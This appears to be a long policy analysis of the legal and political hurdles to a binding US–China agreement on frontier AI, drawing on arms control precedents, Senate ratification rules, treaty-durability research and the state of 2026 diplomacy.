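On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992. These announcements became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

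Bush needed no approval, because the president commands the armed forces and can decide where they keep their weapons. He also had no obligation to the Soviet Union to stick to his decision. The two countries withdrew thousands of warheads from service. Their first exchange of pledges took just over a week, while START had taken nine years to negotiate.

Each side would probably have withdrawn many of these weapons anyway, so it mattered less whether the other side cheated. After the failed coup against Gorbachev that August, both governments wanted warheads out of republics that might soon be independent. The American weapons in Europe had also lost most of their purpose, because Germany had reunited and many of their likely targets were now in friendly countries.

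The initiatives required no inspections or data exchanges, so neither side could check whether the other had kept its promises. Governments outside Russia still do not know exactly how many short-range warheads it has. In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, then at the State Department, said that Russia had not fully carried out its promises. The Russian foreign ministry answered that the promises had been gestures of goodwill and created no obligation. The American steps are not permanent either. In 2023 Congress ordered the development of a new nuclear cruise missile for attack submarines, the kind of weapon Bush had removed from those submarines.

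### Applying a treaty before it is in force

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention lets states apply all or part of a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. Unless they have agreed otherwise, a state can end its provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party.

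By the summer of 1992, the Soviet Union had broken up and some of its successors had not finished ratifying the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. The states involved agreed to apply the treaty provisionally from 17 July so that inspectors could start checking each country's tanks and artillery. The last ratifications arrived that autumn, and the treaty entered into force in November. The US Senate had approved it in 1991, so provisional application let the United States begin before other countries' legislatures had finished, without bypassing the Senate.

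The maritime boundary agreement between the United States and Cuba shows how long presidents can keep an agreement in effect without Senate approval. It has been before the Senate since the late 1970s. According to Mulligan, the executive branch has kept it in operation through a series of two-year executive agreements. Few people object to the boundary, and observing it requires little sacrifice. An arms limit that a third of the Senate opposed would attract more attention each time it came up for renewal.

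A treaty that a country applies provisionally usually creates legal duties for it, even without ratification. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos under the Energy Charter Treaty, which Russia had signed and applied provisionally but never ratified.

### The arms control statute

A president who wants to limit American weapons without the Senate must consider a law Congress first passed in 1961. Section 2573 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code bars any action under an act of Congress that would "obligate" the country to "reduce or limit" its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", unless the president uses the treaty power or Congress passes "further affirmative legislation".

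The SALT I Interim Agreement met this requirement because Congress passed a law. The requirement did not apply to Bush's 1991 initiatives, because they did not oblige the United States to do anything, or to the Iran deal, because it did not limit American forces. But provisional application of an arms treaty would normally create an obligation, so a president would probably need the Senate's consent or a statute first.

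The wording may leave a gap. Until 1994 the section referred to action under "this chapter or any other law", but the phrase is now "this chapter or any other Act". A president could argue that the section does not cover an agreement based only on constitutional powers, because such an agreement does not depend on an act of Congress. This reading is untested, and relying on it would defy Congress's evident purpose.

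It is even less certain how the section would apply to AI. It does not define "armaments", and its drafters had missiles and soldiers in mind. The table gives the most natural reading of the text for some hypothetical commitments. No court has ruled on any of them.

| Hypothetical binding commitment | Would section 2573 require a treaty or a statute? |
|---|---|
| A limit on the number of autonomous weapons | Almost certainly |
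| A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons | Unclear, because it restricts how forces operate without reducing them |
| A cap on the computing power used to train any model, including military ones | Probably, if the armed forces would otherwise exceed it |
| The same cap, for private firms only | Probably not, unless a court treated models or chips as armaments |

A cap on private firms is hard to classify because the Pentagon buys AI models from them. If the cap kept the armed forces from getting a more capable system, opponents could call it a limit on armaments. The section would probably not cover any of these commitments if governments made them political rather than legally binding, since they would not then "obligate" the United States.

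### Duties on private firms

Even an agreement outside section 2573 would need a law to bind private companies, because the president's authority to order an army unit to give up its artillery shells does not extend to software companies.

In 1948 the United States and Canada made an executive agreement to keep Canadian seed potatoes from being sold as food. A Virginia importer, Guy W. Capps, Inc., promised its supplier that it would use a shipment for planting, but sold it to a grocery chain. The government sued and lost. In 1953 a federal appeals court ruled that the president could not regulate imports this way, because the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce and Congress had provided a different procedure. The Supreme Court upheld the result on other grounds.

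In 1952, the Supreme Court limited presidential power over private companies when it ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to avert a strike during the Korean War. In an influential concurring opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the court held that the president could not order a state's courts to follow a treaty obligation that Congress had not made enforceable.

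Presidents have more freedom to make agreements without a Senate vote where Congress has long accepted the practice. To free American hostages in 1981, the United States agreed to end private lawsuits against Iran and send the claims to a tribunal. The Supreme Court upheld this, partly because presidents had been settling such claims since 1799 and Congress had accepted it. Presidents have no comparable history of regulating AI developers through agreements with foreign governments.

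Existing laws let a president impose some duties on AI firms quickly, but the next president can remove them just as quickly, and a court can strike down an order that goes beyond the statute. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to require companies to report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

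### The constitutional objection

The Constitution describes one way to make a treaty, which requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Critics of congressional-executive agreements, including the law professor Laurence Tribe, argue that important international agreements must therefore be approved this way. If a simple majority could approve the same agreements, they argue, the framers' higher threshold would protect very little. John Yoo accepts congressional-executive agreements on subjects that the Constitution assigns to Congress, such as trade, but thinks arms control requires a treaty.

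Defenders reply that the Constitution does not forbid other kinds of agreement and that Congress has authorised them since 1792, when it let the postmaster general make arrangements with foreign post offices. Bruce Ackerman and David Golove argue that developments around the Second World War made the congressional-executive agreement a full alternative to the treaty. Most scholars now agree with them, at least where Congress already has power over the subject.

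The defenders have a good answer to Yoo on arms control. Congress raises and funds the armed forces, so it could scrap a missile by law without consulting any foreign government. Presumably it could also approve an agreement to scrap the same missile in return for Soviet cuts. Yoo's argument is weaker still against an agreement about commercial AI developers, because regulating commerce is one of Congress's central powers.

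The courts have not settled the question and may never. Opponents challenged the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which Congress had approved by ordinary majorities, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2001 that the choice between a treaty and another form of agreement was a political question outside its authority.

Senators themselves defend the two-thirds rule. When they approved the conventional forces treaty in 1991 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, they declared that they would consider militarily significant arms limits only as treaties. This is stricter than section 2573, which also allows approval by legislation. A later Senate could ignore the declaration, but a president who chose legislation would still need that Senate's votes to pass it.

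Pressure from senators has already changed the form of two agreements. American senators demanded that SALT II and the Moscow Treaty of 2002 be treaties, according to Swaine's *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, which corrects the common claim that Moscow insisted on Senate approval for both. Russia did want the 2002 agreement to be legally binding, after the Bush administration had suggested parallel pledges.

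### Whether other agreements last as long

Hathaway argued in 2008 that the United States should use congressional-executive agreements for nearly everything it does by treaty, partly because they can be more reliable. A president who ratifies a treaty may still need Congress to pass implementing legislation, while a single law can approve an agreement and put it into effect. For the Chemical Weapons Convention, a single law would have avoided the eighteen months in which the United States owed inspections it could not enforce. She also argued that a president would generally find it harder to leave such an agreement than a treaty, because both houses had passed a law.

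Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, tested whether the two kinds of agreement last equally long. He tracked 7,966 agreements the United States made between 1982 and 2012, using the State Department's annual list of treaties and other agreements in force. He counted an agreement as having ended in the year it disappeared from the list. He then applied survival analysis, the method medical researchers use to compare how long groups of patients live.

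The method estimates the chance that an agreement still in force will end in a given year. Small differences in that chance compound over time. If, hypothetically, 1% of treaties and 3% of executive agreements ended each year, 74% of the treaties but only 40% of the executive agreements would still be in force after thirty years.

Nyarko found that treaties lasted significantly longer than executive agreements, even after accounting for the subject, the partner country, the president and party control of the government. He concluded that a treaty is a stronger promise, and that if the United States stopped using treaties, it would lose a way to show it is serious.

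His critics accept that treaties stay on the list longer but doubt that this makes them stronger. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) points out that Nyarko did not control for how long the parties meant an agreement to last. For example, the United States made four agreements with Taiwan in about a decade to supply surplus farm goods, each replacing the last as prices and needs changed. Nyarko's method would count every replacement as an ending, even though the cooperation continued.

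Koremenos also looked at 76 agreements involving the United States, from a random sample of 234 in the United Nations' treaty collection. Executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a fixed term and to deal with uncertain conditions. A fixed term can make a demanding agreement possible. Coffee-exporting countries accepted quotas in 1962 partly because they could renegotiate them later, and Brazil's share of the total fell from 39.2% to 30.8% by 1983. Some permanent treaties last because they require little of the countries that join them.

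Swaine describes another weakness in the State Department's list: it does not record why an agreement ended. The United States may have withdrawn, the other country may have withdrawn, or the two may have replaced the agreement with a better one. Only an American withdrawal shows much about whether the United States keeps its promises. The list also includes agreements that a party is violating or that everyone has forgotten.

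Presidents may also choose treaties when support is already broad, and an agreement with broad support would probably last longer in any form. Nyarko was cautious about claiming that the treaty form causes the difference. His study is evidence against the idea that the two forms are interchangeable in practice, but it is little help in predicting what would happen if a president submitted the same arms agreement to both houses instead of the Senate alone.

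Hathaway's claim about withdrawal also has problems. Many agreements of either kind have exit clauses, which a president can use lawfully. Koremenos found such clauses in about 70% of the agreements she sampled. In 2018 the Justice Department advised that President Trump could leave NAFTA without asking Congress, because the law approving it did not restrict withdrawal. He negotiated a replacement instead, so no court ruled on the question. The United States joined the World Health Organization through a joint resolution of Congress in 1948, and Trump withdrew the country in January 2026 after giving the one-year notice the resolution required.

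Presidents have been equally able to leave treaties that the Senate approved, such as the ABM and INF treaties. Those treaties each lasted about thirty years, far longer than the Iran deal, but leaders of both parties supported them when they took effect. Majorities in both houses opposed the Iran deal from the start. This difference in support probably explains more of the gap in how long the agreements lasted than the two-thirds vote does.

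Congress can try to make any agreement harder to leave by writing a restriction into law. It did so for NATO in December 2023, when it barred the president from withdrawing without either a two-thirds Senate vote or an act of Congress. No president has tested whether that restriction is constitutional. A similar clause in a law approving an arms or AI agreement would give a foreign government more assurance than a president's signature alone, though that government would have to trust the courts to enforce the clause.

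## Who would have to approve a binding agreement on frontier AI

By late November 2026, the United States and China had not published a draft of a binding agreement on frontier AI, so neither the US Senate nor the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress had anything to vote on. Governments had written one treaty on AI, but it barely covers the training of the most capable models. The United States and China had also started a dialogue, which creates no legal duties. American companies had made safety pledges to the White House, but these do not bind any state.

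### What governments have agreed

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Parties must ensure that public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party can apply the same rules to private companies or deal with them by other means. The convention excludes national defence, lets parties exempt national security work and mostly leaves out research on unreleased systems. A company could train a model far more powerful than today's without breaching the convention.

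The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. This is a much easier requirement to meet than that of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which 44 listed states must ratify. By mid-2025 the convention had more than a dozen signatories and no ratifications. The Biden administration signed it on the day it opened but did not send it to the Senate. China took no part in the negotiations, so it can join only by invitation after the convention enters into force.

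The United States and China have held their own talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but official talks then lapsed until May 2026, according to the Indian news agency IANS. In September 2026 they held what China's commerce ministry called the first AI dialogue within their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it.

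Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

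The governments then set the second meeting for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had already described a more modest agenda in a speech covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which would not oblige either government to adopt them.

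Trump and Xi also discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent described the result in a television interview the next day, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said in one sentence both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes and that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A drone that picks its own target would break the first rule but might be allowed under the second.

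VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", which is broader than Bessent's version and does not mention the armed forces. Xi and President Biden had been more precise in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included this in its written summary of the meeting.

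### What companies have promised

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document describes four layers of oversight at each company: internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee that checks whether the company has fixed the problems found by the other three layers. Trump called it "morally binding".

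The signatories of the AI safety pact wrote that they "believe" each company "should" have the four layers. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States argues that government lawyers would strike both words from an enforceable contract, because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. The signatories used "will" only when they promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

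The Biden administration had obtained more detailed pledges in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on how well their public disclosures showed they had kept the eight commitments. The average score was 53%, and the highest, OpenAI's, was 83%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

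The study scored public disclosure, so 53% is not quite a rate of compliance. A company could protect its weights well and publish little about how, since the details would help an attacker. But customers and the government cannot rely on protection they cannot check, and a foreign government would have even less reason to trust it.

### What a binding agreement might contain

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research organisation that expects human extinction if anyone soon builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs using more than 10^24 computing operations and require governments to monitor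 those above 10^22. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, or twenty times the proposed cap.

Governments would have to find and register AI chips and move them into monitored data centres. The rule would apply to any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 16 of them would need about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and five years to reach the cap. Without a limit on clusters, a developer could exceed the cap by secretly using more chips.

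The draft would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. It relies on the United States and China to lead the coalition, so ratification by other countries would not make up for the absence of either. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a less drastic agreement in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, under which companies could train models above a computing threshold if they passed audits of the model, their security and their risk management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development it judged too risky. This would probably be easier on the companies than a fixed cap, but may be harder for a legislature to accept. Unlike a cap, whose terms senators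 would know when they voted, the audit treaty would give officials from several countries the power to stop an American company's work later.

In a June 2026 essay in Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued for an international ban on superintelligence. He wants the United States to ban it at home first and then negotiate an agreement whose members would use sanctions, export controls and shared intelligence against anyone outside the agreement who tried to build superintelligence. The essay does not cover which states would have to ratify the agreement or how legislatures would approve the ban.

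Miotti is optimistic about enforcement because so few companies can make the necessary hardware. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines TSMC needs, and satellites can spot large data centres. But satellites cannot show what a data centre is computing. Inspectors who could find out might also learn trade secrets or see military work, which is the monitoring problem Coe and Vaynman describe. The supply chain also increases the number of governments whose cooperation matters. The Dutch parliament would have to approve a treaty before the Netherlands could join. Taiwan could hardly join, because Beijing claims it as part of China and Washington does not recognise it as a state.

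### The approvals needed in Washington and Beijing

The number of people who must approve an agreement depends mostly on whether it is binding and whom it restricts. The table lists the approvals that four kinds of commitment would likely need.

| Commitment | In Washington | In Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binding exchange of test methods and incident reports | The president | The party leadership, acting through ministries |
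| Non-binding rule on humans in military decisions | The president, as commander-in-chief | The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs |
| Binding cap on training by companies | Two-thirds of the Senate or a law passed by both houses, and in either case a law that binds the companies | Probably the Standing Committee, plus new rules for companies |
| Binding cap that also covers the armed forces | The same, with the defence committees much more involved | Probably the Standing Committee, once the military has agreed |

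Everything the two governments have agreed to so far belongs in the first two rows. Trump could do all of it without Congress's approval, and his successor could drop it the same way.

A treaty limiting the AI models companies may train would go to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, chaired by Jim Risch, an Idaho Republican, in the Congress that ends in January 2027. The law to enforce the treaty on companies would have to go through other committees and also pass the House. In the Senate, it would probably go to the Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, who proposed in September 2025 letting AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations. A president could therefore win the Foreign Relations Committee's support for the treaty and still fail to get the law passed.

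Definitions would cause trouble before either vote. On the day of the White House accord, Trump signed an order telling his science adviser to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days, by 28 November. If the term covers all AI, as it does in Trump's speeches, a treaty banning superintelligence would ban chatbots that Americans already use.

The formal steps are simpler in China, where the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress can both ratify a treaty and pass the law to implement it. China also already requires developers to register some AI models before release, so it has officials who could enforce new limits on companies. The harder bargaining would happen earlier, inside the party and the military. Xi heads the party, the state and the armed forces, so no other official could openly refuse him. But he would depend on the military to tell him what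 China would give up under a cap.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. The trade officials who run the US–China dialogue have not tested how much of that advantage the military would give up, because they have no authority over the armed forces.

China might also object to the timing of a cap. In September its commerce ministry accused the United States of seeking "technological hegemony in AI" and trying to monopolise computing power, according to Common Dreams. Many Chinese officials would see a freeze while American companies are ahead as the same policy in treaty form. Xi has also promoted open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he has offered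 it to developing countries as an alternative to expensive Western systems. A treaty that required governments to control who runs a powerful model would be hard to reconcile with releasing such models openly.

### Counting senators

Seventeen Democratic senators, led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, wrote to Trump on 23 September 2026, the day before his summit with Xi. Their letter is the best evidence so far of Senate support for an agreement. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that they wanted a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use advanced models, with technical means of checking compliance. They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development.

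Ten days earlier Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, had gone further, calling on Trump to negotiate a "comprehensive treaty" with Xi that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. If Sanders did not also sign Van Hollen's letter, 18 senators had publicly asked for some kind of agreement. That is well under half of the 47-member Democratic caucus, and 49 short of the 67 votes a treaty needs when all senators vote.

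Support for any particular text may be even lower than 18. A senator can want common testing standards but oppose a pause, and the letter's signatories only asked Trump to consider a pause. They did not have to accept anything in return, such as Chinese inspectors in American data centres. Signatories can also easily abandon a letter, as the Republicans who asked to postpone the 1999 test ban vote did.

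A senator who did not sign the letter may still be willing to vote for a treaty. Signing a letter to a president of the other party brings most senators little political benefit, and some may prefer to wait for a treaty text. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer was pressing Trump at the time to restrict China's access to advanced chips. That position is compatible with supporting a treaty, since a country short of chips might have more reason to negotiate, but it appeals both to voters who want to beat China and to voters who want to slow AI development.

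No Republican signed Van Hollen's letter, but some Republican senators are open to regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a budget bill provision meant to stop states from regulating it. That September Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in proposing that developers submit their most advanced systems to the Energy Department for testing before release.

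But support for AI rules at home does not easily lead to support for a deal with China. In January 2025 Hawley proposed a law to cut off AI research, imports and exports between the two countries. A Republican like him might vote for the domestic half of an AI agreement but against the treaty itself. Miotti points out that Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, has called for a ban on superintelligence. So strict limits have some support on the right, but no Republican senator has yet turned it into support for a treaty.

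Trump's position matters more for now, because he decides whether there is an agreement to submit. In September he said "whoever wins AI, wins" and that he wanted to keep America's lead. At the Shenzhen summit in November, he said the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful handling, but that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent has taken the same position, supporting talks on incidents and on human control of weapons while insisting that American companies stay ahead. The Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips three days before Trump and Xi met.

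The winners of the November 2026 Senate elections take office in January 2027. Of the five signatories IANS names, only Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico was due to face voters. The election affects who runs the committees and how many votes a treaty would need from each party, but it would still need many senators from both. Some members of Congress do not want to wait for the new Congress. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat in the House, which does not vote on treaties, called in late November for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence, and wrote that "it can't wait until 2027".

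### Public opinion and industry money

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want AI developed more carefully. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a survey of 2,000 adults in which 64% said superhuman AI should never be developed, or should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. The 64% therefore includes people who would accept superhuman AI once it is proven safe and controllable.

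In a Gallup survey in the spring of 2025, 80% of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules.

Neither survey question mentioned China, a treaty or inspections. Support would probably fall if pollsters described an agreement that China might secretly break, but these surveys don't show by how much. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 even though it was popular with the public.

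The AI industry spends heavily on politics, but so far the money has gone to fights over domestic law. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. It wants light national rules that override state ones. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. Companies willing to spend that much to fight state reporting rules would presumably spend more to stop a treaty that capped their main product.

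AI companies might not all take the same side. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, backed a slower pace of development that September, but told CBS News that the hardest question was what to do if China did not honour it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that people would struggle to keep control of a superintelligence and that researchers needed to change course. Executives who say such things in public would find it awkward to lobby against all limits. They could still oppose a particular treaty because its verification was too weak, as many senators did with the test ban.

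### Whether ratification is the problem yet

For now, negotiation is a nearer obstacle than ratification. The US and China have not settled what counts as an incident, let alone how much computing power a company may use. Chang Jun Yan, who studies military affairs at the S. Rajaratnam School in Singapore, told the BBC before the September summit that a deal between them on AI would be "next to impossible" because each country treats the technology as a core security interest. Two weeks later, they agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, so he was too pessimistic if he meant any deal, but he may well be right about one that slows development.

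Presidents may avoid negotiating a treaty they expect the Senate to reject, so the two-thirds rule could explain why no text exists. A president who wanted limits on frontier AI, for example, might count 18 sympathetic senators and decide not to try. There is little sign of that here, however. Trump has said that he does not want limits, and he gives American leadership as the reason rather than a lack of Senate votes.

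China's position is less clear. Its foreign ministry has criticised "fearmongering" about AI and called for global governance, and Xi has told Trump that the two countries should work together on security risks. None of that commits China to a cap. Beijing risks little by favouring international rules while Washington rejects them, so only a serious American offer would show how far China would go.

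Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their unfinished business from Shenzhen includes tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

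## Which ratification lessons apply to AI, and how an agreement could be designed around them

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that AI agreements already show a version of the ratification gap, but none of their examples involves a legislature failing to approve an agreement. In their account, signing an agreement is an easy way to signal to other governments, while ratifying it is slower because groups at home have to accept it as legitimate. They see the same split in the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, which governments issued at AI summits in 2023 and 2024, in President Biden's revoked executive order, and in AI companies' patchy compliance with their White House pledges. The declarations did not need ratification, the order was domestic, and the pledges came from companies. These are promises without legal force, and a treaty is one of the usual remedies for that.

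Their advice is more convincing than the comparison. They want people who favour limits on dangerous AI to build support, in legislatures and among the public, that can survive an election. They also recommend watching changes of government, industry lobbying and regulators' capacity rather than summit publicity. This advice doesn't settle what an agreement should say, and design may matter more for AI than it did in the Uppsala data. AI changes faster than missiles do, private companies build it, and its military and civilian uses look alike. Two countries also do most of the frontier development, so an agreement might start with very few members.

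### A technology that changes while legislators wait

The research organisation METR tracks AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) estimates that this length doubles roughly every four months. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty against superintelligence, cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The table applies both rates to the time two treaties waited for Senate approval.

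| Treaty | Signature to Senate approval | Doublings of task length | Fall in computing needed for the same capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START | 8½ months | About 2 | About 2-fold |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 51 months | About 13 | About 100-fold |

This is an illustration, and the thirteen doublings in particular are not a forecast. They would lengthen a one-hour task to about 7,000 hours, or more than three years of full-time work, but METR said in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Its tasks also come mostly from software work, and longer tasks are not necessarily more dangerous. The doubling time is also uncertain. If it were seven months, as METR found for 2019 to 2025, the convention's wait would cover about seven doublings rather than thirteen.

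The last column matters more for a treaty that caps computing power. If a cap of 10^24 operations took 51 months to approve, companies could by then stay under it and train models about as capable as those that needed 10^26 operations at signing, which is five times what GPT-4 took. The draft's limit on unmonitored clusters, 16 H100 chips, has the same problem. To hold back the same capability, it would have to fall to about five chips after one year and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict some AI research as well, which would probably add universities to the treaty's opponents.

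Arms control treaties usually deal with technical change by putting the details in annexes that the parties can revise. New START created a Bilateral Consultative Commission for this. The State Department fact sheet *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, 2010) explains that the commission could change the treaty's protocol and annexes as long as substantive rights and obligations stayed the same. Documents in *Treaty text* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2010) show that the commission later settled how much missile test flight data each side would hand over.

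A cap on training is a substantive obligation, so a commission with New START's powers could not change it. An AI treaty would have to delegate more power to its commission, and senators disliked delegating even as much as New START did. The Heritage Foundation's *Twelve Flaws of New START That Will Be Difficult to Fix* warned that the commission's broad mandate could let it add restrictions on American missile defences. According to Lawfare's *New START, Missile Defense, Treaty Amendments*, the Senate responded with an understanding in its resolution that any such limits, including those agreed in the commission, would need the Senate's consent as amendments to the treaty.

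Working through a treaty commission has not always avoided a ratification vote. The 1997 missile defence agreements that held up START II came out of one but still needed ratification, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 111-6*.

Nuclear inspections show that delegation can bring changes into force faster and in more countries. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares two kinds of change at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material stays out of weapons. Member states could adopt some changes by majority vote, such as using new technology at inspections. Widening the scope of inspections required ratification by national legislatures, which took years longer, and the wider inspections still apply in fewer countries. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret nuclear programme,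 the agency also found that its existing agreements gave it powers it had not been using, including taking environmental samples.

Legislators might accept a rule for changing a cap more readily than an open-ended power to change it. A treaty could let a commission lower the cap by no more than a factor of three each year, and require a new vote to go further. Senators would then know the worst case, a cap 243 times lower after five years. But such a rule could not keep up with a sudden advance. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut computing needs about sevenfold at once, as much as nearly two years of ordinary progress.

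Even with that limit, senators would be approving restrictions that Chinese officials would partly control and whose cost nobody could estimate. If each country had a veto in the commission, the United States could protect American companies from restrictions China wanted, but China could also block any tightening.

Senators would also want to know when the limits would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, and found that none set out criteria for ending the treaty altogether. It recommends limits for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing them. This makes the first vote easier, because legislators don't have to agree on what safe AI would look like. But it also gives companies a date to prepare for and conditions they could meet in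 form only. If relaxing the limits required another Senate vote, 34 senators could keep them in place after the danger had passed.

### Companies that can lobby or leave

A government that ratifies an arms treaty can order its army to comply. But AI companies can campaign against an AI treaty before the ratification vote, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest they might also move to a country with laxer rules. They say European rules are already pushing firms out, citing Meta's decision to withhold a model from the EU and requests from dozens of firms in 2025 that Brussels delay the AI Act, the EU's main AI law.

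Neither example shows a company relocating. Meta declined to sell a product in one market, and the firms that asked for a delay were lobbying to change the rules where they already were. The AI Act also covers foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, so a company that moved abroad would still have to comply if it kept offering its models there. The Uppsala team adds that people should be less certain that strict rules drive firms abroad, because stricter verification did not reduce the membership of arms treaties. But that finding is about which states ratify, so it has little bearing on where companies go.

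A company that moves frontier development abroad needs data centres there as well as staff. According to Finke, the fastest any frontier data centre has been built is around four months, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one allows 12 months. A company leaving the United States to escape an agreement with China would need a third country with enough electricity and advanced chips, which the agreement's members could refuse to export. Relocation therefore looks like a modest risk for an agreement that covers both countries, and a larger one for a law in a single country. Smaller developers could leave more easily, and anyone can copy a trained model across a border.

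Lobbying is the more immediate problem, and the chemical industry offers a better precedent for it than any army does. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* argued that inspections would burden even businesses that only used certain chemicals, such as farms. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) notes that industry pressed for limits on inspections during the negotiations to protect its trade secrets.

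The Senate addressed such worries by requiring the president to certify every year that the Chemical Weapons Convention's limits on the most dangerous class of chemicals were not significantly harming legitimate business. This was easy to certify because, as the Arms Control Association pointed out, most chemicals in that class have little commercial use. No president could honestly certify the same about a cap on AI training, because it would restrict the companies' main product.

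The main trade association of American chemical makers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because countries that joined would restrict trade in some chemicals with countries that stayed out. Governments could try the same with AI by allowing advanced chips to be sold only to other members of an agreement. This would be a weak incentive for American companies, which can already buy the chips, but a stronger one for Chinese companies.

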